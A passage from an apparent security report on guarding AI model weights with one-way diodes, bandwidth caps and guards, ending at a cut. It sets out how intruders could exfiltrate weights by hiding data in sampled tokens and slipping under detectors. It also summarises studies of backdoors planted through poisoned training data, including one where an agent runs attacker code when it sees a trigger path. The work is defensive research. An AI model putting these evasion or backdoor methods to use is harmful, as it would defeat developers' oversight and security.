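Some work with a model doesn't need live prompts. Staff could carry in a drive holding thousands of test questions, or a list of topics for the model to use in writing training data for a later model, and the results could leave through the link as the model produced them. This is feasible, but it brings back the portable drive, and the weights could leave through the link too, so a developer worried about theft would have little reason to choose it.

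### Where the sending side has little to steal

The outward link works well in the parts of a developer's network where, as in a power station, little is worth stealing but sabotage could do great harm.

A master store of reviewed code fits that description if it holds no weights. The store is the protected enclave, and it sends each release through an outward link to the machines that need it, including those that hold weights. An attacker who breaks into one of those machines can alter the local copy, but the developer can replace it from the store, which the attacker couldn't alter. New versions still have to get into the store, presumably on drives and after human review, and a malicious change that the reviewers miss will go out with the release. This procedure suits material that changes rarely and that everything else relies on, such as operating systems, reference datasets and the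 software that screens training data. It is too slow for experimental code that researchers change every hour.

A diode that only lets data out protects the originals in the store from tampering, but it doesn't keep the copies secret. Dutta's table of defences includes test answers among the things worth keeping in the protected zone, which works only if the store never sends them out.

An outward link is safe for logs from equipment that has no access to the weights. Door locks, cameras and power meters can report to an outside monitoring centre, and because the link carries nothing back, nobody can use the centre to unlock a door or disable a camera. A data centre's chillers and generators are ordinary industrial machinery, so the plant operators' reasoning applies to them unchanged.

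Logs from the machines that hold weights are more useful to investigators and much more dangerous to export. The NCSC and its partners advise plants to let a message cross a boundary only if its structure and values match a fixed format. A log limited to a few numeric fields leaves less room for stolen data than free text does, but a hostile program could still hide data in the last digit of each temperature reading. Exporting these logs is defensible only if something other than the logging software also limits how much data the link can carry.

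The people who read these logs can't send a question back or order a machine to stop, so they have to call somebody inside the enclave. But if they see signs of theft, they can unplug the receiving end of the link themselves.

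## The case for two separate one-way links, one in each direction

An enclave that serves a model must receive prompts from users and send them answers, and a single one-way link can't do both. A developer could install one link in each direction, screen everything that comes in and put a guard on everything that goes out. But the two rules from the 1970s, applied together, seem to forbid any connection to an enclave that needs both secrecy and integrity.

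### Why nothing may cross

Write E for the enclave and O for the network outside it. The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, so C(E) > C(O). Tampering with the enclave would also do the most damage, so I(E) > I(O). Under the two rules together, information may flow from *a* to *b* only if

C(*a*) ≤ C(*b*) and I(*a*) ≥ I(*b*).

Sending an answer from E to O requires C(E) ≤ C(O), and sending a prompt from O to E requires I(O) ≥ I(E). Both conditions are false, so the enclave can neither receive prompts nor return answers.

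Sandhu showed in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) that when a single label covers both secrecy and integrity, a program at any level can read or write only objects that carry exactly its own label.

Designers have two known ways to handle the conflict between secrecy and integrity. They can label the two separately and look for parts of the system that need only one. They can also let a few trusted programs break a rule after checking the data.

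### Separate labels

Lipner (1982), in *Non-Discretionery Controls for Commercial Applications*, judged the military rules reasonably successful, meaning that people accepted the systems that used them and got useful work done. He then looked for a way to use the same controls in ordinary commercial computing, where integrity matters at least as much as secrecy.

*Lipner's Model*, a university lecture by Young, lists what such a business needs. Users must run existing software, not write their own. Programmers must develop and test on a separate system, and a special process, controlled and audited, must move finished programs into production. Managers and auditors must be able to see the system's state and its logs. A weight enclave has similar needs, including the ban on programming inside and the logs for outside staff.

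Lipner's solution gives every program and file a secrecy label and an independent integrity label. Sandhu describes the scheme as having three integrity levels, two integrity categories, two secrecy levels and three secrecy categories. A label can include any combination of its categories, so there are 3 × 2² × 2 × 2³ = 192 possible pairs of labels. Lipner used nine of them. System programs have the highest integrity. The audit trail, a record of what everyone has done, has the highest secrecy, and only system managers can read it. Every program can add entries to it, so under the integrity rule it can't have a high integrity level.

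Separate labels do not help an enclave that really does need the highest level of both, because the derivation above already treats C and I separately. They help if the developer can split the enclave. Suppose that a vault holds the master copy of the weights and a serving zone holds working copies that answer users. Both have to keep the weights secret. But if somebody corrupts a working copy, the developer can replace it from the vault, so the serving zone can have a lower integrity level. The two rules then permit these flows:

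| Place | Secrecy | Integrity | May send data to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store of reviewed code | Low | High | All the others |
| Vault | High | High | Serving zone |
| Serving zone | High | Low | None of the others |
| Users outside | Low | Low | Serving zone |

Prompts can now enter the serving zone without breaking either rule. A diode pointing out of the vault delivers new weights to the serving zone and keeps anything harmful in the prompts away from the master copy. In a chatbot service, only the answers still break a rule. They break the secrecy rule because they have to go from a secret place to a public one. Training breaks the integrity rule because it turns strangers' web pages into weights that the developer wants to trust.

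Using the lower label means accepting that an attacker may one day control the serving machines, so whatever checks their answers has to work even if that happens.

It is less clear how well separate labels work in practice. Sandhu reported that vendors had built the combined secrecy and integrity rules into several operating systems, databases and network products, mostly for the military. But seven years later, Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) wrote in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* that Biba's integrity labels had seen little practical use, partly because Biba never explained how to decide which programs deserve a high level. They also knew of no attempt to implement Lipner's scheme.

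### Programs that may break a rule

Even Lipner's scheme needs an exception to the secrecy rule so that its system control programs can write from a higher secrecy level to a lower one.

Sandhu describes the usual form of such an exception, in which information may flow from the high level to a sanitizing program and from that program to the low level, but never directly from high to low. This doesn't fit the normal mathematics of the model, in which information that may flow from A to B and from B to C may also flow directly from A to C. Designers therefore tend to treat sanitizing programs as special cases outside the model.

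Karger and colleagues, who worked at IBM, brought the special cases inside the model. They gave each program separate levels for reading and for writing. Leaving aside the rules for starting other programs, a program *s* may read *a* only if

C(*a*) ≤ C_read(*s*) and I(*a*) ≥ I_read(*s*),

and may write to *b* only if

C_write(*s*) ≤ C(*b*) and I_write(*s*) ≥ I(*b*).

When a program's reading and writing levels are equal, these rules are the same as the old ones. A guard that releases answers has a writing level for secrecy below its reading level, so it can read secret material and write to a less secret place. A screening program has a reading level for integrity below its writing level, so it can read untrusted data and write to a more trusted place. An independent laboratory evaluates the program's code, and a certifying body then signs the code together with its permitted levels. The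 better the evaluation, the further the program may lower the secrecy of what it releases.

Their main example is a smart card that stores loyalty points for an airline and its partners. A car rental company's program works out how many airline points a customer has earned and writes the number to a file. The company does not want the airline to see everything it knows about the customer, so a small downgrading program, evaluated to a higher standard than the rental program, inspects the file, removes the rental company's secrecy label and passes the file to the airline's program. The rental program does not have to be free of bugs, because it cannot release anything itself.

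A guard for model weights would have to be much better than that. Karger and colleagues reproduce tables from the Yellow Books, the US Defense Department's guidance on how thoroughly to evaluate a system for a given risk. The method subtracts a rating for the least-cleared user from a rating for the most secret data. Secret data on a system with uncleared users scores 3 and calls for the second-highest grade of evaluation. Top Secret data with uncleared users scores 5, which the tables mark as beyond the state of the art. A public chatbot would be at that end of the scale, because the weights are the developer's most valuable secret and anybody can open an account. Verification tools have improved a great deal in the decades since the tables were published, so the tables don't show that such a guard is impossible today.

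A person can also do the checking. Sandhu notes that the rule against writing to a lower security level applies to programs, not people, because an organisation trusts a cleared employee to put only unclassified information in an unclassified document. The employee still has to log in at the lower level to write it, in case the software is hostile. A human reviewer could release research results this way once a day, but not millions of answers an hour.

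### A separate check on each path

Governments already build gateways with two paths. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the general type a cross domain solution, an assured system that controls the flow of information between networks with different security policies. For networks classified SECRET or TOP SECRET, the Australian manual requires isolated paths for upward and downward traffic (*ISM-0635*) and independent security functions on the two paths (*ISM-1522*).

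British advice has been similar. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a supplier's brochure, sets out separate flows for import and export, with hardware that enforces the direction of each. The import side also has a protocol break, where the equipment extracts the content from incoming network packets, discards the packets and builds new ones, so an attack hidden in their structure doesn't get through. The brochure is older than the NCSC's 2026 guidance, which relies less on any single device but is compatible with separate paths.

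In a weight enclave, a prompt could travel as follows. A web server outside the enclave receives the prompt from the user over an ordinary two-way connection and gives it a number. A screening computer checks its length and format, rewrites it in a fixed form and sends it through the inward link. The model produces an answer with the same number. Inside the enclave, the guard checks that the answer is plain text of a permitted length, with nothing attached, and sends it through the outward link. The web server then uses the number to match the answer to the user.

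To the user, the system looks like any other chatbot. Neither link needs a return channel, because the request and the answer are separate one-way messages. No acknowledgement crosses either link, so if a message gets lost, the web server resends the prompt after a timeout.

Inbound screening can require signatures for code and fixed formats for most data, but a prompt is free text and users can write almost anything in it. Refusing every prompt that might manipulate a model would make the service useless. The outbound guard can enforce the form of an answer but can't easily detect a few bits of the weights hidden in the choice of words. Checking the form isn't enough if answers can also be long and numerous.

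### RAND's secure inference data center

The most detailed proposal to use diodes for this purpose is *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), from RAND, an American research institute. It describes purpose-built facilities for running trained models under attack from the most advanced states. The facilities are meant to reach Security Level 5, a term that Thiergart and colleagues trace to RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

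The design relies on strict partitioning of the system, one-way diodes, and what RAND calls formally verified cross-realm protocols. A protocol is formally verified if someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification. "Cross-realm" probably means that these protocols govern messages between the partitions. RAND wants the combination to protect the secrecy and integrity of the weights, the algorithms, and the data that users send and receive.

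RAND's method covers everything from the initial concept to the circuits. Each part should have only the features its job requires, and the parts that matter most for security should get formal proofs. Limiting features helps with the proofs, because a small program with one job is far easier to verify than a general-purpose operating system.

RAND's summary does not specify the number of diodes, where they sit or which way each one points. A facility that runs a model for outside users has to take in requests and return answers, but that alone doesn't show that its outer boundary has two diodes pointing in opposite directions. The diodes could instead separate partitions inside the building. The proposal therefore supports using diodes in an enclave that serves a model and protecting secrecy and integrity at once, but it doesn't specifically support using two opposed links.

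RAND says the design has limited general use because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed and few people can enter the building. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would make an inward link much easier to screen, because the link wouldn't have to carry a stream of new code. But it also makes the design unsuitable for a research enclave, where people change code all the time. The design covers inference, not training.

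According to RAND, developers could build such a facility today with proven technologies. But RAND also recommends that developers and others start on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is more about the components than the complete facility.

### Two one-way links can add up to a two-way connection

An ordinary fibre connection already consists of two one-way strands, so two diodes pointing in opposite directions work like a normal cable, but cost more, if nothing checks the traffic.

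If both checks fail, an attacker can carry out every stage of an ordinary break-in without sending anything the wrong way along a diode. The first prompt exploits a flaw in the serving software and plants a program. The program collects information about the system and hides a report in the next answer. The attacker reads the report as a customer of the service and sends new instructions in another prompt. Eventually the program starts sending out the weights.

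New Zealand's GCSB gives the main argument for two separate links. It explains in its manual that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get the information out. This is part of GCSB's reason for requiring better-evaluated diodes on more highly classified networks.

The argument is correct but doesn't fully resolve the objection, because the attacker in the example uses one path to get in and the other to get out. Separate paths also limit what an attacker gains by taking over either checking device, a benefit the manual only implies.

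If a single gateway handles traffic in both directions, an outside attacker who exploits one flaw in it controls a machine that can both send data into the enclave and pass data out. With separate paths, an attacker who takes over the screening computer controls a machine whose link to the enclave only carries data inward. The guard on the outward path is harder to reach, because no signal from outside can travel up that link. The attacker has to get into the enclave first and attack the guard from there, and the only feedback they can receive is what can be hidden in answers the guard already lets through.

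A strict one-way link reduces either P(entry) or P(exit | entry) to zero for a network attacker, whereas a pair of links leaves both above zero but is meant to keep them small. If, for illustration, each check had a one in ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in a hundred. But if the two computers used the same software library to read messages, a flaw that defeated the screening would probably defeat the guard as well, and the chance of both failing would rise towards one in ten. This is why the word "independent" in *ISM-1522* matters. A developer that took it seriously would want different code on the two paths, and preferably different suppliers and administrators.

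For a public chatbot, even one in ten is optimistic for the inward link. The screening has to admit free text from strangers, and an attacker can try thousands of variations from many accounts. A careful developer would assume that something hostile will eventually get in and set P(entry) close to 1. Preventing theft then depends mostly on the guard.

### If only one check fails

Suppose the screening fails and the guard holds. The attacker's program may run on the serving machines, where it can falsify answers, delete the working copies or shut down the service. It can't send out the weights unless it can disguise them as permitted answers. If the developer has split the enclave, the master copy is safe from this program, because the link from the vault carries nothing back. The developer can wipe the serving machines and reload them.

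If the guard fails while the screening holds, outsiders still can't get in through the outward link. But anything hostile already inside the enclave can send the weights out, as it could with a strict outward link.

So the pair gives the weights two layers of protection against an outsider on the network but only one against an insider. Losing the guard is also the worse failure, since nobody can recall stolen weights. A pair can never protect secrecy better than a strict inward link, or integrity better than a strict outward one, but it gives the developer a model that people outside can use.

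Better chips could reduce the dependence on the guard. On ordinary hardware, a program that takes over a serving machine can both read the weights and write the answers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an accelerator (a chip that runs AI models) that can only perform inference. It would have a small set of instructions, with no general-purpose commands that a program could use to copy the weights. The weights would sit in write-once storage, connected only by fixed pathways to a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs.

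With a chip like that, a hostile program on the serving machine would have no instruction for reading the weights out, and a failed guard would expose users' conversations but not the model. The chip would also have to withstand a state attacker who physically obtained it. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the current standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly written with such attackers in mind, and leading firms estimate that suitable protection will take 18 months to four years to develop.

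## The case for two-way traffic with a limit on how much leaves

A guard has to judge whether an answer hides part of the weights, which is hard to do with free text. Counting the bits that leave is much easier, and it may be enough, because model weights are unusually large for a secret. A list of spies' names fits in one email, but a frontier model's weights may fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. The answers people want from the model are short by comparison. On this view, a link's outgoing capacity matters more than its direction, so a developer could let traffic flow both ways and put an outbound cap on the enclave, a hardware limit on how much data can leave per unit of time.

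### The cap in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues rely on such a cap at each enclave's boundary in their draft standard. The isolated network around the enclaves can cover several sites, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

The cap appears under SC-7(10), a control in NIST's catalogue that requires organisations to prevent the theft of data. NIST suggests measures such as inspecting packets and looking for hidden messages. Thiergart and colleagues keep this kind of monitoring but add the cap, a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth that should hold even if attackers get past every other defence and nobody notices the theft.

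Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives. That would include a copy of the weights sent to another enclave. It would also include most of the traffic in a training run spread over several sites, because machines that train one model together constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They mention a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day by drive.

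The draft doesn't give a number for the cap. Each organisation has to work it out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the appendix lists the thresholds as an open question. The approach explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A developer for whom this is false needs other controls.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the outputs small. A developer can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and summarise results before sending them. The protected model can also send only the plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside run it. These savings could matter a lot because the main user they have in mind is a developer whose models do most of its AI research. The public can't reach such a network, but thousands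 of AI systems doing research day and night might produce as much text as a public chatbot.

### How long a theft would take

If a thief wants S bytes and the connection carries R bits per second, the theft takes at least

t = 8S/R

seconds, since a byte has eight bits. One terabyte leaves in about 13 minutes at 10 billion bits per second (10 Gb/s), a common speed for a data centre link. At one million bits per second (1 Mb/s), it takes about 93 days.

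The cap can't be lower than the legitimate traffic. Suppose a service produces 100,000 tokens a second across all its users, where a token is a word or part of a word. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count about 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The service then sends 1.7 Mb/s. A thief who took over all that capacity would have the terabyte in about 54 days. These sizes are examples, not any developer's real figures.

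A developer can also calculate the cap from the delay it wants, using R = 8S/t. For the theft of one terabyte to take a year, the cap has to be about 254,000 bits per second, or roughly 15,000 tokens a second. The example service would have to reduce its output by a factor of nearly seven to stay under that cap.

Whether a delay of months is enough depends on what happens in the meantime. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anybody can react, one that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to find and stop it, and one that takes many months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. The example service's 54 days falls between the last two, so the developer would still need staff who are good at detecting intruders.

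The theft could take much less time if the same model runs in several enclaves. An attacker who has broken into *k* of them can take a different part of the weights from each, which cuts the time to 8S/(*k*R). With ten enclaves, each capped at 1 Mb/s, 93 days becomes about nine. The developer therefore has to set one limit for all the copies together. Compression may also make S far smaller than the stored model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker willing to do some retraining afterwards could compress weights 16 to 100 times.

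### The upload-limits proposal

The blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) gave an early detailed version of the idea. Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security and thought the basic idea was already well known. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any thief who didn't enter the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

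Greenblatt's main argument is that a model's total output over its lifetime may not be much larger than the model itself. A developer that expected to run its best model on vastly more text than it trained on would usually do better to spend more on training, so total use should exceed the training text by a factor of ten or a hundred at most, and perhaps not at all. Under a common rule of thumb, a model trains on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In addition, most of the tokens a model handles are prompts, which don't need to leave. The argument is weaker for cheap models, which developers build to produce enormous amounts of text relative to their size.

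If the total output is smaller than the model, the developer can limit the total as well as the rate, which prevents the whole model from ever leaving over the network. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

Greenblatt made this estimate for GPT-6, which did not yet exist, assuming that its weights would take up 100 terabytes. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token they would be the same size as the weights, and at 17 bits they would take up 1,700 terabytes, 17 times the size. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the compression. In an experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got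 below one bit per token with small models, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

Anthropic has put a preliminary version into practice. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its weights, and that its security systems could block traffic if bandwidth use was unusual. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies they weren't that low yet. The company also had to find out, as part of this work, what data was leaving its internal systems and why.

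### Compressing the answers

Greenblatt's method for shrinking the output uses a second, weaker model that the developer can risk losing. One copy runs inside the enclave and another outside. When a prompt arrives, the strong model writes an answer, and the machine inside encodes each token using the probability the weak model assigned to it. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. The machine outside uses its copy of the weak model to reconstruct the answer, then sends it to the user.

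Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of the size it takes up at 17 bits per token. When they also trained versions of the small model for particular topics and chose one automatically for each prompt, the figure fell to 10%. At that ratio, the example service would need 170,000 bits per second, which fits under the one-year cap. Stealing the terabyte at that rate would take about 18 months.

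This is difficult in practice because both copies of the weak model have to compute identical probabilities, and computers that run large models often produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. A small mismatch can garble everything after it.

The same paper also tests a much more extreme method. A weak model outside answers the question, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about that answer, and then revises it, so only ten bits have to leave. The weak model corrected 23% of a set of school mathematics problems that it had got wrong and the strong model could solve. But it corrected 19% when it answered the ten questions itself, so most of the gain came from checking its own work. The strong model had also seen the correct answers. For now, a developer that wants users to benefit from its best model probably has to let whole answers out.

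### Checking the answers

The 54-day estimate assumes that the thief can use every bit the service sends. A thief who did that would replace all the answers with stolen data, and users would complain. A more careful thief would hide the data in answers that look normal. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random from several likely candidates, and a program that controls the choice can use it to encode the stolen data.

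Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues take away most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers in advance. A trusted second machine, which also has the weights, can then repeat the calculation and check whether the server chose the right token. The same small differences between runs that make compression difficult also cause some honest tokens to fail the check, so a thief can pass off tokens carrying stolen data as honest mismatches. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the output usable for theft. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

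A patient thief can keep each answer's irregularities too small to prove anything. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up the evidence over many answers. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1% if honest traffic stays like the traffic they calibrated on. In simulations where the thief didn't know the random numbers, it caught every attack on all four models they tried, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

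A thief who knew the random numbers did better by changing a token only when two candidates were almost tied. On one model, this thief sent 0.03 bits per token, and the method never raised an alarm within 250 answers. At that rate, stealing a terabyte from the example service would take more than 80 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the tests.

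### Secrets that fit through any cap

A cap can't protect a key, and it can't protect some algorithmic insights either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND in July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), uses this term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit in a few sentences and so have no natural "size defense". Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

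The formula shows how large the difference is. The sizes are again examples:

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 1 Mb/s | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years |
| Code for a training method (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| A page of notes on the method | 3 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 24 seconds |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under 0.001 seconds | A quarter of a second |

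A cap of 1,000 bits per second would allow about 60 uncompressed tokens a second, shared among all users. Even at that rate, the code could leak in an afternoon.

These ideas can be worth as much as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

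This is a weak argument, though, for choosing an inward link over a cap to protect ideas. Researchers know the training methods they devise, and under the SL5 draft they write their code outside the weight enclaves. A one-way link at the enclave's boundary would not protect what they remember or what is on their laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At their highest level of protection, the most sensitive work happens only at approved sites with no outside network connection, where staff might also live.

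Keys are a stronger argument against the cap, because they can exist only as data inside protected machines. The SL5 draft allows weights to leave on encrypted drives. Somebody who steals such a drive, or copies it on the way, needs only the key, which could leave almost instantly under the cap but not through a strict inward link. With a cap, the developer has to protect the keys by other means. Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips to store their keys where the host computer can't read them, and two people to approve sensitive operations involving the weights' keys.

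### What an intruder can do with a slow connection

A strict inward link caps outgoing data at zero, and any higher cap lets an intruder receive replies. A typed command and its result may take a few thousand bits, so a 1 Mb/s limit would hardly slow the intruder down. They could explore the enclave, find and fix their crashed programs, and look for keys. The acknowledgements in ordinary two-way traffic can also carry hidden data, even when no reply is due.

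Greenblatt worried that attackers could use the model where it is, without stealing it and with nobody monitoring what they ask. The answers would be small enough to fit under the cap on outgoing data, but a link that only carries data inward would block them.

A cap on outgoing data also does not protect integrity, because a false command or a poisoned file can still come in at full speed, and either can be tiny. The SL5 draft relies on screening incoming data to address this. Two-way traffic also lets the attacker see the result and try again, which a one-way inward link would prevent.

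A cap on outgoing data lets answers and logs leave the enclave, but the developer has to recalculate regularly how much protection it gives. An inward-pointing diode blocks outgoing data however large the model is and however many people use it. If use of a capped service grows tenfold, the developer has to raise the cap tenfold, compress the answers further or turn customers away. If it raises the cap tenfold and the model hasn't grown, stealing the weights takes a tenth of the time. Developers will usually face commercial pressure to raise the cap.

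A developer can also combine a cap with one-way links. Greenblatt suggested making some incoming cables physically one-way, so that fewer cables could carry data out. In an enclave with one link in each direction, the cap would go on the outward link, behind the guard. If the guard failed, a thief would need 93 days to take the example model at 1 Mb/s, instead of 13 minutes at 10 Gb/s.

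## Whether theft or tampering is the greater danger

The inward link and the outbound cap are both designed to prevent theft, and they rely on screening and backups to deal with tampering. The outward link is designed mainly to prevent tampering, which plant operators also put first for safety. A pair of links guards against both harms, but a developer still has to decide whether to spend more on screening what comes in or on guarding what goes out.

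### What a thief gets

The best-known study of how to protect model weights considered only theft. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry about how attackers might steal, copy or mimic the weights of frontier models. Training such a model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, and often proprietary techniques. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids all of this. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

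The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who misuse its service, but it can't do any of this when the model runs on someone else's computers, and it can't get the copy back. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

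RAND studied the theft of model weights and left the model's integrity out of scope, though it called integrity important. It did not conclude that theft is worse than tampering. It chose weights over other things a thief might want, such as the architecture and the training data, partly because weights are easier to protect, since they are large and few people need to read them in full.

### Why tampering may be worse

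Nevo, the study's first author, has since asked for broader protection. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal to the US government, calls for securing AI systems against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. One of Nevo's examples is a foreign state that plants backdoors in an American system and saves them for a war. A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor saved for a war would cause the company no losses in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

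Nevo also points out that businesses increasingly rely on AI to defend their networks. Relying on a compromised AI makes those networks less secure. This is probably the strongest reason to fear tampering more than theft. Stealing a model gives a state roughly what its rival already has, whereas secretly controlling the model its rival uses to write software and look for intruders could let it do damage wherever that model is used.

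In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues similarly warn that hostile input could lead models that do AI research to sabotage it, weaken the security code they write or leak protected weights. In the last case, tampering is a step towards theft, so a design that ignores integrity may also fail to protect secrecy.

Official guidance names both harms without ranking them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, lists data exfiltration, model theft and data poisoning together as major threats. The SL5 draft aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability alike, but one passage suggests an order. It bases the choice of building standards on whether a developer is worried about stolen weights and keys or "also" about sabotage and other threats, which treats theft as the minimum that any developer must plan for.

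### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Tampering would be a lesser concern if an attacker had to control a large share of the training data. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

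Each model was trained on the usual 20 or so tokens of text per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they repeated the training three times for every combination of model size, text length and poison count. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

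The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of its training tokens, yet the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

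The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results have limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and not a very dangerous one. The largest model was small compared with frontier models. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage, survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

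### Later experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that check with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on Anthropic's own machines.

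The backdoor survived, and the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle agent and 13.1% for the smallest. On ordinary test tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command and scored about as well as clean ones, so a normal performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

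This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack, though. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents may not be enough for other backdoors an attacker might want.

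Getting documents into the training data looks feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an automated comment on a random web page ends up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from those pages, and 5.5% of the rest got through a typical developer's filters. The overall chance is

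0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to land 250 documents, which is within reach of commenting software.

More reassuringly, the same study found that clean fine-tuning removed much of the poison's effect. The poison had made models prefer one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model eleven times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more. The results may differ because the two teams planted different behaviours in different kinds of document, but neither team trained a model anywhere near the size of those a weight enclave would hold.

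Tampering with fine-tuning data can also be hard to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the model answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius. Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. The effect survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a filter given exact details of how the attack worked and a second model that reworded every answer.

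But in the main tests every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. An attacker would probably have to supply most of a fine-tuning dataset, perhaps as a contractor. Far fewer people are in a position to do that than can post on the web.

### What a developer can repair

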